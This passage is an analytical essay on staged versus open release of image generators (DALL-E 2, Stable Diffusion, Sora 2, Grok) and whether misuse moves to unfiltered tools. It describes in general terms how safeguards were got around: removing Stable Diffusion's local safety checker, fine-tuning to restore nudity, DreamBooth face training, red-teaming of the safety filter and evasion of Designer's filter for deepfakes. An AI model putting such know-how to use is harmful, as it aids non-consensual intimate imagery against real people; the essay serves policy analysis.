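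The number of free images each user could make fell sharply at the same time. During the preview a user could make 50 images a day, according to Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR. That is about 1,500 a month, compared with 200 in the first month of the beta and 60 a month after that. NPR may have counted prompts rather than images, in which case the cut was even larger. Jang was still describing "a lot of unknown unknowns" in the week that OpenAI sent the first of its million invitations.

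On 19 September OpenAI lifted the ban on uploading faces. *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022), on the blog Nono.MA, reproduces the email in which OpenAI said many users missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and editing family photographs. A reconstructive surgeon had used the system to show patients the likely results of an operation, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. OpenAI said better safeguards now allowed it to lift the ban, and The Decoder reported that the new filters also blocked fewer innocent requests. Users still needed the consent of anyone in a picture they uploaded, but OpenAI could not tell from a photograph whether that person had agreed.

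OpenAI had recently treated its ban on uploads of people as a matter of principle. In the KQED interview, Ahmad called the ban "a concerted effort" against disinformation and said OpenAI did not want to allow such uploads. KQED published the interview on 26 September, a week after OpenAI had started allowing them.

OpenAI dropped the waitlist two days later. It said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and that learning from real use had made wider access possible. Users were making 2 million images a day, so every day and a half they made as many as users had in the first six weeks of the preview.

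In November OpenAI opened the API so that other companies could build DALL-E into their products. Microsoft was adding it to its Bing search engine and a design app, and Mixtiles, a photo company, used it to make wall art. OpenAI told these companies that its built-in filters would handle "the challenging aspects of moderation". The number of users had doubled in five weeks.

### The jump in July

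OpenAI described the expansion as gradual, and it was until July. If OpenAI kept to its limit of 1,000 people a week, it admitted about 9,000 people in the nine weeks between its May and July announcements. At that rate, admitting a million would have taken a little over 19 years. In July it invited a million people, and by late August more than a million were using the service, according to Analytics India Magazine. That is roughly 170,000 new users a week, or 170 times the earlier rate.

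OpenAI already had most of the 1.5 million DALL-E 2 users it reported when it ended the waitlist in September, so that step widened access less than it might seem. To test its safeguards with many more users before committing to wide access, the company would have needed a step between 10,000 users and a million, but it announced none.

Millions of people had signed up for DALL-E 2 by July, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available in Beta* (2022). Rival generators were appearing that summer, and they may have affected when OpenAI widened access.

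### The uses and limits of a waitlist

A waitlist limits the number of pictures, so human reviewers can look at a meaningful share of them. It also protects the servers, which OpenAI's officials worried would break down if too many people used the system at once. Some of the caution of early 2022 would therefore have been necessary even for a harmless product.

A waitlist also makes a ban a heavier penalty. A user banned in June 2022 would have had to rejoin a queue of millions to get another account. After 28 September the same user could try to sign up again immediately, although anyone who had paid by card would have been easier to recognise.

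Finally, a waitlist exposes mistakes while they affect few people. In April, DALL-E 2 refused to draw "a pig with the head of a sheep", probably because the words "pig" and "head" set off a filter against bullying. When a few hundred testers run into a fault like this, the developer can fix it before it annoys a million customers. Early testing can also expose gaps in the filters. NPR found that the service blocked pictures of blood but would draw a man with "red liquid" on his face.

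But a small group is a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose that one user in 10,000 wants to make a sexual fake of somebody they know. The chance that a random group of 400 people includes at least one such user is

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

or 4%. Among 9,400 people, roughly the number OpenAI would have admitted by July, the chance is about 61%. A million people would include about 100 such users. A developer could therefore watch the first group closely, find nothing, and still have a serious problem on the day it opened the doors.

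Even these figures make the preview look better than it was, because they rest on the assumption that OpenAI chose its users at random. OpenAI did not select the people who joined after September, and they did not have to wait, so the first group's good conduct is weak evidence of how the later users would behave.

Hany Farid, a Berkeley specialist in faked images, made a similar point in July. He told NPR that "people are going to find ways around the rules" and that, with a million new users, deeply troubling examples were bound to appear.

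### No published threshold

OpenAI did not set a threshold for admitting more people in any of its 2022 announcements. The company could have promised, for example, to expand only if confirmed violations stayed below a certain rate, or if outside testers failed to get past the filters in a certain share of attempts. Instead it cited its growing confidence, a word Jang used in May and again in July. A product page describes the whole process as "Phased deployment based on learning".

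Without a threshold, it was hard for outsiders to tell what result would have made OpenAI stop widening access, or whether it continued because the safeguards had passed a test, because it had more servers, or because it wanted customers. OpenAI published its rate of confirmed violations in May, when it had few users, but did not update the figure in its announcements of July, September or November. Later figures would have been more useful. Even if the rate had stayed at the May maximum of 0.015% and applied to every image, 2 million images a day would have meant up to 300 confirmed violations daily.

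OpenAI had some excuse, because the field had few agreed measures to base a threshold on. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the industry had no standard way to measure bias. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, had written that this lack of standards left developers to set their own release policies. But OpenAI could still have set and published its own threshold.

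### The argument over learning from real use

OpenAI's main argument for the preview was that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a new tool. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that this made it worthwhile to "get in contact with reality". In July OpenAI called wider access an important part of responsible deployment, because it lets the company learn more about how people use the system.

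The argument is sound but limited. A safety team would be unlikely to think of the surgeon's use of DALL-E 2. OpenAI's later work on DALL-E 3 also supports the argument, since prompts from real early users got past the protection of public figures more often than artificial ones did. However, when OpenAI reported its lessons in September 2022, it described those about safety only in general terms. It was more specific about features, saying that artists' feedback had led it to build Outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its borders, and a way to save collections.

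If more users always teach the developer more, the argument can also justify any expansion of access. A developer needs some idea of what it expects to learn from the next thousand users and how much harm it will accept to learn it.

Vox's writer objected that many of the problems were already known. DALL-E 2 drew lawyers as white men and flight attendants as women, and OpenAI had published such examples itself. Some experts wanted the industry to hold back new systems until research on these problems had caught up. OpenAI conceded in its document on risks that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest in similar technology. A waitlist does nothing to prevent such investment and may encourage it. NPR reported that the exclusivity created buzz, which spurred a free imitation, DALL-E Mini.

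Other critics thought OpenAI was too closed. The company accepted that a hand-picked preview was not inclusive and could favour certain groups, but it judged limited access the right starting point overall. The bigger difficulty was that outsiders had so little to work with. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) reported trying 14 deliberately difficult prompts in April, after one of them received access, and looking at ten pictures for each. At least one picture fully matched the request for five of the prompts, but all ten did so for none of them. This was a useful early test of the model's understanding, but it rested on 140 pictures and did not examine the safeguards.

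Twenty-three red-teamers could look for misuse more systematically, but two months was a short time to test a system that would soon have millions of users. Outside researchers also complained that they couldn't trace the cause of stereotypes in the images because OpenAI kept its training data secret. They could report a problem to the company, but they had no independent way to check whether it had made the right fix.

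### Sora 2

OpenAI staged access again when it launched Sora 2, which generates video with sound, by invitation on 30 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company blocked all video uploads at first, restricted uploads of images of realistic people, and did not let users generate videos of public figures from text. These rules resemble those for DALL-E 2's testers in the summer of 2022.

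OpenAI later improved its treatment of consent. In 2022 users only had to follow a rule that they needed permission to upload someone's picture. Sora 2's cameo feature let people opt in to the use of their likeness and control it, and OpenAI blocked videos of real people who had not opted in. Outside testers from OpenAI's Red Team Network tried to get past the safeguards, and the company used their findings to adjust its filters and blocklists.

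This time OpenAI also published test results at the start. It ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model built to comply with them, and measured how much of the unsafe material its safeguards stopped. The share ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. In the same tests, the safeguards let through between 94.6% and 99.1% of harmless material, depending on the category. This is much better evidence than OpenAI gave for DALL-E 2 in 2022, but the company again set no threshold for admitting more people. It said only that it would keep learning from use and that some safeguards might change.

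Sora did not last long enough to show much about the method. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that OpenAI shut it down in March 2026 because it used too much computing power. The company presumably only announced the decision in March, since a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives 26 April as the date the product became unavailable. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI cut Sora along with other side projects that took up too many servers. By October 2026 OpenAI was planning to bring it back.

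## The open release of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, while OpenAI was still inviting its first million DALL-E 2 users. Stability AI had also planned to widen access in steps, but its steps were much shorter, and the last one, releasing the weights to the public, was irreversible. Researchers received the weights 12 days before the public, and someone leaked them during that period.

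### Twelve days of staged access

Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion to testers on Discord, whom it admitted in waves. In its launch announcement of 10 August, the company reported that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. DALL-E 2's early users had made 3 million images in six weeks.

On the same day, the developers offered the weights to researchers. Applicants had to submit academic credentials, the technology site CDM reported. They also had to accept short terms, which the lead developer, Patrick Esser, later replaced. The old terms, preserved in the project's change log, allowed only research and forbade recipients to share the weights without consent (Esser, 2022, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*). The developers called the arrangement "an experiment in safe and community-driven publication".

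Stability AI's period of staged access was very short. The announcement already promised a public release "soon", and Stability AI, like OpenAI, set no test that the model had to pass first. In a chat message on 26 July, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, had said he expected to release the model on 5 August. The message became public through the judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a lawsuit that the picture agency brought in the High Court of Justice in London.

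While studying the model, the researchers also had little chance to test its main safeguard, a filter called the safety checker. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) points out that the developers added it only three days before the public release.

By then the weights had leaked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August, a week after the researchers got access. Someone reportedly leaked the model on the message board 4chan, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after the first release, which better fits the date of the public release.

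A leak of this kind was always likely. Suppose that each of 1,000 recipients had a one in 1,000 chance of passing the file on, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. OpenAI took no such risk with its testers, because it sent them pictures and kept the model.

Stability AI had already announced the public release, so the leak did not cause it. But the leak ended staged access in practice, because a stage is useful only if the developer can keep the next group out. After 17 August, a longer research stage would have held back people who followed the rules, while 4chan's users already had the model. The developers could not recall the leaked copies or add a safety checker to them.

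### What the developers published

Stability AI announced the public release on 22 August, but the files were on the pages of CompVis, the research group at LMU Munich where the other lead developer, Robin Rombach, worked. The High Court of Justice found that CompVis had put version 1 online, though Stability AI usually gets the credit for publishing it. The company had supplied the computers, taken part in the development and publicised the launch.

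The finding is narrow, because Getty chose not to argue that the two were jointly liable, and hardly any witness evidence addressed the point. But it shows how an open release can blur responsibility. OpenAI alone decided which safeguards DALL-E 2 would have. Stable Diffusion came from a company, a university group and a second start-up, with help from several volunteer organisations, and even a court with access to their private messages struggled to work out who had done what.

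The package contained four versions of the weights, 1.1 to 1.4, along with the code to run them, a licence and a model card describing the model's training, uses and limits. Stability AI said the recommended version needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory and advised people to use Nvidia graphics cards. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* puts the training at 150,000 hours of specialised processor time, but anyone with a good gaming computer could now run the resulting model for free.

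The model card describes the model as "intended for research purposes only", although the licence allowed commercial use. The misuses it lists include impersonating people without their consent, spreading disinformation and depicting extreme violence. It also warns that the training data contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". Whoever downloaded the model was left to add those mechanisms.

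The developers supplied two safeguards with their code, the safety checker and an invisible watermark. The watermark was a short hidden text that the program wrote into each picture so that software could later recognise it as machine-made. Both safeguards depended on a few lines in a script on the user's own computer.

People with no interest in misusing the model quickly found uses for it. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) describes what outsiders made in the first week, including a graphical interface, a Photoshop plugin and instructions for running the model on a Mac. One user turned a crude drawing of a domed city into two detailed paintings with the same layout. Willison had never managed to get an exact composition from DALL-E with words alone.

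### The licence

The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence lets anyone use, change and share the model free of charge, as long as they avoid certain uses. The developers adapted it from the licence for BLOOM, an open language model. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, licences in this family combine free redistribution with restrictions on behaviour.

The licence forbids using the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, defame or harass people, or spread false or personal information to harm others. It also bans some uses that have little to do with pictures, such as giving medical advice or predicting who will commit a crime.

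The list does not mention pornography or pictures of real people. A fake nude of a classmate would still break the licence, because it is harassment and, in many places, a crime. But a user could make a harmless picture of a politician on a skateboard, which DALL-E 2 would have refused. The licence's rules are based on what a user does to other people, which is closer to the actual harm than a banned word is, but they can be enforced only if somebody discovers the violation.

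On paper, the developers have several ways to enforce the license. Users are accountable for the pictures they make. Anyone who passes on the model, modifies it or builds a service on it must impose the same restrictions on their own users. The copyright holders (Rombach, Esser and contributors) could in principle sue anyone who broke the terms. They also reserve the right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise" and to update it. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

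In practice, the developers cannot monitor or restrict a program that runs offline. The watermark shows which model made a picture but not who used it. Even a victim who traced the user would generally have to rely on the law rather than the licence, because the licence is an agreement between the developers and the user.

The licence has more force against a company that builds an app on Stable Diffusion, or a website that hosts altered versions, than against someone making sexual fakes at home, who has little reason to read it. Such a business has a known address and a reputation to protect, and it may drop a customer or remove a file when someone points to the terms.

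### The safety checker

The safety checker checks images after the model generates them. According to the version 1.4 model card, reproduced in *Stable Diffusion v1-4* by the hosting company DeepInfra, it compares them with "known hard-coded NSFW concepts". NSFW ("not safe for work") refers to sexual or otherwise explicit material.

Rando and colleagues worked out the details from the published code. The program first passes the picture through CLIP, which turns both images and words into lists of numbers. If a picture matches a phrase, the two lists point in similar directions. The checker holds 17 fixed lists, each made from a word or phrase for something it should block, and measures how closely the picture's list x aligns with each concept's list c:

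cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, and the checker blanks the picture if its score for any concept is above that concept's threshold.

If a picture resembles any of three further concepts, all depictions of children, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds so that a weaker resemblance to a sexual concept is enough to block the picture.

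The developers published the concepts only as numbers, not as words. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. The researchers recovered the words and found that the checker screened only for sexual content, not for violence or gore. This mattered to companies building on Stable Diffusion, which might have assumed that the checker covered more.

Like DALL-E 2's filters, the checker blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker rejected 8 of 15 results. It rejected none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, a man, or a woman. CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts, for reasons unrelated to what the pictures showed.

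The bigger difference from DALL-E 2 is that the checker runs on the user's computer, so users can remove it without the developers knowing.

Stability AI introduced the checker as a way to remove pictures "that may not be desired by the model user" and said that users could readily adjust it. By that description, the checker protects users from unwelcome images, such as a nude in response to an ordinary prompt, but was unlikely to stop a user who wanted one. A teacher or the maker of a children's app would have good reason to keep it on.

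### DreamStudio and the download

Stability AI also ran the model as a hosted service, DreamStudio, which opened to the public at about the same time. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that DreamStudio restricted sexual and violent prompts, as DALL-E 2 did, but that the downloadable model would not. DreamStudio charged just under $12 for about 1,000 prompts, or a little over one cent each. OpenAI charged about 13 cents for a prompt that produced four pictures.

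The company was therefore offering the model with filters while directing people to a copy without them. Two days before the research release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, one of the company's partners, warned in a group chat that someone might take the open model, generate "horrible things" and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion. The public would hardly distinguish the filtered service from the unfiltered file if both had the same name. Passos suggested calling the academic model something else, but the developers released it as Stable Diffusion.

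The download was harder to use. Users had to either download the code and weights from separate websites and set up a computer to run them, or install several programming tools and download the weights through those. According to *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), a summary of the Getty case by the law firm Orrick, the court treated people who ran the model locally as technically skilled and DreamStudio's users as less so.

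By mid-October, Stability AI had counted over 1.5 million DreamStudio users and more than 200,000 downloads of the open version, according to a press report cited by the High Court of Justice. That is more than seven DreamStudio users for every download. This ratio understates the open model's reach because one download can power an app with thousands of users, and nobody counted the copies that people passed on. Still, many people evidently preferred a filtered website to an unfiltered program they had to install.

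The table below compares DALL-E 2 in August 2022 with version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion as a user would have downloaded it. NPR (2022) reported that when DALL-E 2 refused a prompt, it also warned users that they could lose their accounts for repeated attempts.

| Safeguard | DALL-E 2 | Downloaded Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Removed sexual and violent pictures | Selected attractive pictures, but adult material remained |
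| Prompt filter | Refused forbidden requests | None |
| Check on finished pictures | Software on OpenAI's servers | Safety checker for sexual content, which the user could remove |
| Pictures of public figures | Blocked | Allowed |
| Uploads of realistic faces | Blocked | Allowed |
| Human review | Reviewers examined flagged pictures | None |
| Penalty for misuse | Warning, then loss of the account | Possible legal action under the licence |
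| Later improvements | Reached every user at once | Reached only users who chose to install them |

The differences were greatest for pictures of real people. In the week of the release, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, writing in the Taipei Times, used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of Boris Johnson dancing with a young woman and Tom Cruise walking through the ruins of Ukraine. DALL-E 2 would have refused both requests. Most of the pictures looked fake, though Olson thought some could fool a gullible viewer.

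Stability AI still divides its safeguards in much the same way. *Stable Safety* commits the company to filtering prompts and generated images in its hosted services. For downloadable models, the company relies on the licence and on filtered training data.

### The argument for open release

Mostaque's main argument, he told Olson, was that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control such models. He argued that if OpenAI and Google decided who could use image generators and which pictures were acceptable, they would be making cultural decisions for the whole world without having been elected. Olson agreed with this part of his argument and added that large technology companies were bound to steer AI towards their own interests.

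He also thought the cautious companies underestimated people. He conceded to the press that some users would be unpleasant, but he called the attitude of many AI enthusiasts "paternalistic and somewhat condescending". He expected 99% of users to have good intentions. He also expected hundreds of thousands of developers to build on the model, and some of them to make tools against abuse.

Stability AI made a more commercial case for open release in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to the US Congress. It argued that openly released models would let developers adapt the technology and build new products, and would give workers and firms across the country access to it. The company compared its models to paintbrushes and Photoshop, with which "the user ultimately determines the content".

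Mostaque argued that realistic fakes were inevitable. He said people would stop believing what they saw once they learned that anyone could make such a picture on a phone in a second. When Olson remarked on the irony of the name Stability, he replied that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway".

The study of Stable Diffusion's safety checker shows what openness allows. Rando and colleagues could find the checker's gaps because they had its code, and they reported them to the developers, who admitted that the filter was far from perfect. The researchers could not have examined DALL-E 2's filters in this way, and they criticised OpenAI too for not disclosing exactly what it blocked.

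The argument that most users have good intentions is weaker. If 1% of users mean harm, 200,000 downloads would give the model to about 2,000 such people, each able to make images in bulk. The comparison with Photoshop has a similar problem. Olson noted that a skilled person might produce a better fake in Photoshop, but Stable Diffusion was free and needed far less skill, so many more people could try.

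Olson objected mainly to the word "democratizing", which Stability AI had used in its announcement. Giving a product away makes it widely available, Olson argued, but democracy also depends on governance. There was little evidence of oversight for Stable Diffusion, and its use after the release would be "largely unpoliced".

Mostaque answered that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model. Olson conceded that this counted for something, and the discussion was wider than the one OpenAI had held with its 23 red-teamers. But the participants were people who wanted the model, and the people most likely to appear in fakes against their will had no particular say. Mostaque had also boasted to TechCrunch that only Stability AI's 75 employees had voting rights. That kept investors from controlling the company, but it left the company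 about as self-appointed as the people in Palo Alto.

The objection also applies to OpenAI, since the public had no vote on its content policy either. But OpenAI could still change its rules in response to criticism, while the release of Stable Diffusion could not be undone.

### Version 2.0 and the limits of filtered data

Three months later Stability AI tried filtering the training data, a safeguard that users could not simply switch off. On 24 November 2022 it published version 2.0 on its own pages, with Rombach now on its staff. The team had trained the model from scratch on new data. Software from LAION estimated the probability that each picture was unsafe, and the team set the limit at 0.1, which the model card calls "conservative". Even a picture rated 85% likely to be harmless would be discarded. OpenAI had also preferred to remove too much rather than too little when it filtered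 the data for DALL-E 2.

Many users were angry. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of the Discord group Unstable Diffusion, who complained that such limits kept AI from becoming a useful tool, because "an artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything". The complaint concerned art as well as pornography, since nudes have a long history in art.

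Users also noticed that adding popular artists' names to a prompt no longer had the same effect. Version 2.0 used a different text encoder, which probably explains much of the change. Some users suspected that Stability AI had removed those artists' work from the training data, but according to The Decoder, the company had not singled them out.

Mostaque replied that anyone who missed the nudes could fine-tune the model to bring them back, and that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model trained on both explicit pictures and pictures of children. Image generators can combine concepts that appear separately in their training data, so such a model can produce sexual images of children even if it was trained on none. A developer who wants to prevent this has to remove one of the two kinds of picture from the training data, and a general-purpose model that can't depict children would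 be of little use to families, schools or publishers.

The second reply is strong, but the first undermines it. If a user can easily retrain the model to generate nudity, the altered model will again be able to generate both things. The filter then keeps Stability AI from publishing a dangerous combination, but users can still recreate it.

OpenAI had also relied on the possibility of fine-tuning when it filtered DALL-E 2's data strictly. This possibility makes strict filtering the safe choice for a hosted model, because only the developer decides what to add later, but anyone can add content to a model with open weights by fine-tuning it.

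Fine-tuning also takes far less work than the original training, because the model can already generate images. Olson gave the example of someone with many photographs of Donald Trump, who could retrain Stable Diffusion to produce more accurate fakes of him. The same method works for private people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) links Stable Diffusion and other open models to the rapid growth in access to image generators, and examines their use for fakes of identifiable people.

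Filtering the training data still has some value in an open model. Rando and colleagues thought it was likely to be much more effective than any filter on finished pictures. The official version, if left unmodified, is worse at making explicit images. Restoring the ability takes some knowledge, a set of suitable pictures and a deliberate decision, which is a real obstacle for someone acting on impulse.

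But one person with the necessary skill can overcome the obstacle for everyone else. The licence allows users to share altered versions as long as they pass on the restrictions, so that person can fine-tune the model once and thousands of others can download the result.

Many users did not need an altered version, because version 1 was still available. According to *Stable Diffusion*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, Stability AI tried in a later update, in July 2023, to stop the model from making some of the most objectionable content. App developers could still remove the new protections or build on an older release, the review said.

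Stability AI changed the filter's settings in version 2.1, which it released in December 2022, a few weeks after the protests. In November 2023 it introduced version 1.6 through its hosted platform and, according to the High Court of Justice, did not release the weights. Withholding them gave the company the control over prompts, images and updates that OpenAI had kept with DALL-E 2.

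## Whether misuse moved to unfiltered generators

People whose prompts DALL-E 2 refused could use Stable Diffusion instead. Hany Farid told KQED in September 2022 that only the least restricted tool matters. He went further that December in AIhub's *Text-to-image AI* (2022), writing that Stability AI had made the decisions of Google and OpenAI "largely irrelevant". If he was right, a filter on a popular service annoys honest users while protecting almost nobody.

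### Farid's claim as arithmetic

Farid's claim depends on displacement, the movement of blocked users to another tool that does what they wanted. Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk, the harm that a release adds, by first asking what the threat is, how bad it already was, and what defences existed. They then ask what harm open models add, how easily new defences could deal with that harm, and what the analyst has assumed.

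The answer depends on the comparison. Someone who compares Stable Diffusion with Photoshop and someone who compares it with DALL-E 2 can reach different conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. To judge DALL-E 2's filters, the useful comparison is between the images they blocked and the images that the blocked users made anyway. A simple model is

harmful images avoided = B × (1 − s × q)

where B is the number of attempts the filter blocks, s is the share of blocked users who switch to another tool, and q is the share of those who succeed there. The model treats each blocked attempt as one person who wants one image.

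Take some invented numbers. A filter blocks 1,000 attempts, 30% of the users switch, and 80% of those succeed. Then 300 people switch, 240 of them get their image, and the filter has prevented the other 760:

1,000 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 760

Farid's claim holds only if s × q is close to 1, meaning that nearly everyone switches and nearly everyone who switches succeeds. Even if both shares were 95%, the filter would still prevent about 98 images in 1,000. Farid's laboratory found Stable Diffusion easy to set up, but most people who want to humiliate an acquaintance are not computer scientists and may find it harder.

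The total can hide large differences between users, though. Suppose that 125 of the 1,000 blocked users are determined offenders who all switch, while only a fifth of the other 875, the casual users, do. The overall share is still 30% and the filter still prevents 760 images, but it prevents 735 of the 875 images that casual users wanted and only 25 of the 125 that determined offenders wanted. If those 125 were the worst images, the filter achieved much less than the total suggests.

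The model also leaves out repeat use. Someone who wanted one image from DALL-E 2 can make hundreds with an unfiltered program. If each of the 240 people who successfully switched made five images, they would produce 1,200, more than the filter had blocked.

Nobody appears to have tracked what refused users did next, so the evidence on whether misuse moved to unfiltered generators is indirect. Abusive images made with Stable Diffusion do not prove that anyone switched from DALL-E 2, because many Stable Diffusion users may never have tried a filtered service.

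### Intimate images made with open models

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. People were making it with Photoshop long before Stable Diffusion, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a bot on the messaging app Telegram that used earlier software to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But the older methods generally took skill or gave unconvincing results.

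*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the aftermath of the two 2022 releases. Researchers got some explicit images past DALL-E 2's filters, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used it to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. Stable Diffusion let users switch off its safety checker, and within months people were using it to make such images on a large scale.

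The early victims were mostly celebrities. That changed after September 2022, when a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth let users teach the model a new face from three to five photographs. Almost anyone could then become a target, because a few pictures from a school yearbook or a social media page were enough.

Most abusers never had to learn any of this, because other people built undressing apps, which are websites and bots that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer publishes model weights, hobbyists fine-tune them for explicit images, and app makers offer the resulting models through a simple web page. They cite the research firm Graphika, which found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. That figure doesn't measure how many images were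 made, and it may count a person who tried several sites more than once.

The apps also advertise. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post on X that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Such advertising reaches people who would not have looked for an unfiltered generator, so it probably raises s.

Comparing versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion offers a test of how users respond to a filter. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from version 2's training data, while version 1 remained available. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a website where people share altered models, and found 37,075 explicit models built on version 1 and 186 built on version 2. They present this 199-fold difference as evidence that filtering the training data works.

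The difference in the number of explicit models overstates the effect, because version 2 was also unpopular for other uses. Models built on version 1 included 0.49 explicit models for every non-explicit one, compared with 0.20 for version 2. This implies roughly 76,000 non-explicit models for version 1 and 930 for version 2, an 81-fold difference. Version 2's general unpopularity therefore accounts for most of the gap in explicit models, and the part specific to explicit content is a factor of about 2.5.

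One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 because it could not make explicit content. If that was a common reason, the filter caused large-scale displacement, since users stayed with an earlier version that was just as free and easy to get. Many of them presumably wanted legal erotica of imaginary people, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to that of abusers.

A clearer case came later from Civitai, a site that had hosted many models fine-tuned to reproduce a particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined thousands of altered models there and on Hugging Face to see how easily the public could get such tools. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations. Users then organised to save the banned files, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found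 more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but according to Kamachee and colleagues, some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models the publication's journalists had pointed out. The files had clearly moved, but it is unknown how many of Civitai's users followed them. 404 Media had called the ban a "major blow" to the people who made such images.

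### Undressing tools in a browser

Hugging Face also runs models in Spaces, small web apps that anyone can use for free in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested these apps for the research group AI Forensics.

In June 2026 the group collected the most popular Spaces for 14 tasks, up to 100 for each, and used a language model to review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the output, mostly with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The researchers then tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces with a plain one-sentence request to undress the person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied.

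To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each prompt and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions, of which 73%, or about 790, were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people.

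Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a minimum, because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But the figure could also be too high, because they counted identical submissions once, and ordinary requests such as "remove background" are more likely to recur word for word than detailed sexual ones. Some users probably also rephrased their request after the error message. The researchers stored no identities, so they could not say how many people were involved, and they did not know how many of the pictures showed real people.

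Even so, the tests show how much easier switching has become. In 2026 a refused user could open another image generator in a browser, instead of having to install Stable Diffusion, find a suitable model and learn to use it, as in 2022.

This change also gives Hugging Face a chance to intervene. No company oversees an open-weight model running on a home computer, but a model in a Space runs on Hugging Face's servers, where Hugging Face can check it. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to make intimate images, and argued that Hugging Face could do the same.

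### The Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X and drew over 45 million views before they were removed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer*. By then, Stable Diffusion had been free to download for 17 months, and undressing apps had millions of visitors. Yet 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the images to 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, a free Microsoft service with filters. Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*.

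These users had a strong interest in sexual fakes and belonged to a community that could have taught them to use an unfiltered open model. They still spent their time finding ways around Designer's filter, presumably because Designer was free, convenient and good at drawing celebrities.

Microsoft then strengthened the filter. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user who complained that the tool was "toast" and now drew generic women instead of the celebrities named in the prompts. The complaint suggests that the fix worked and that the user found unfiltered generators less attractive, though the user may have switched to one later.

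Some of the images may not have come from Microsoft's tool. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes 404 Media's more cautious wording, that Microsoft's was "at least one tool" the Telegram group used.

### Grok in January 2026

A much larger case began on 29 December 2025, when X let users alter other people's photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), users only had to type a request such as "put her in a bikini". Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply.

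*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) uses data from an analytics company to count the pictures that Grok posted on X. Grok posted 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

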